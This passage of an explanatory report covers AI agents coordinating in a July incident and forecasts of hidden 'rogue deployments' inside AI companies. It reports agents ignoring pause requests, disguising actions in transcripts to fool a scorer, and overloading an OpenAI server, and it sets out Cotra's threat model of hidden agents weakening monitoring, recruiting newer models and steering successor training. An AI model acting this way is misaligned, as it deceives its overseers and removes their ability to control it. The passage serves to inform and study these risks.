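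Agents working together achieved things that Wijk and colleagues think none could have done alone. The agents divided up research, shared tools and passed unfinished work to agents with more time left. They also got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts and warn that this may have made the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

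### Copies that stay inside

A model might not need to escape. METR calls AI systems that run without their developer's knowledge or permission "rogue deployments." According to Vermes's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*, METR expected, in a study that began in February 2026, that how robust such deployments could plausibly be would increase substantially within months.

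Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the July incident, expects leading agents to be able to maintain a hidden deployment inside an AI company within about six months, or by early 2027 (*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, 2026). She stresses that this is her personal view. In her account, the hidden agents would weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer models, while people kept supplying chips and handing over more of the company's work. Eventually the agents could control how the company develops its next models.

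This route avoids most of the obstacles in this section. A hidden group that used 1% of the computing capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would have about 17,400 H100-equivalents, which would cost $380 million a year to rent. The group wouldn't need them for a large training run. The company would already be training a successor with its own data, code and engineers, and the group would only have to influence the result. Chan and colleagues also warn that AI systems with goals of their own could "poison" the development of their successors.

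Cotra's forecast depends on whether models would try to do this, as well as whether they could. The July agents put little effort into hiding from people. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents disguised their actions in the record, but they did this to prepare to fool the scorer. Cotra thinks they could easily have concentrated on fooling human investigators instead. Even so, a hidden group would have to keep its use of the company's systems small enough to escape notice. On 4 July, the agents sent so much traffic through one of OpenAI's servers that it crashed, and the security team began to investigate the next day.
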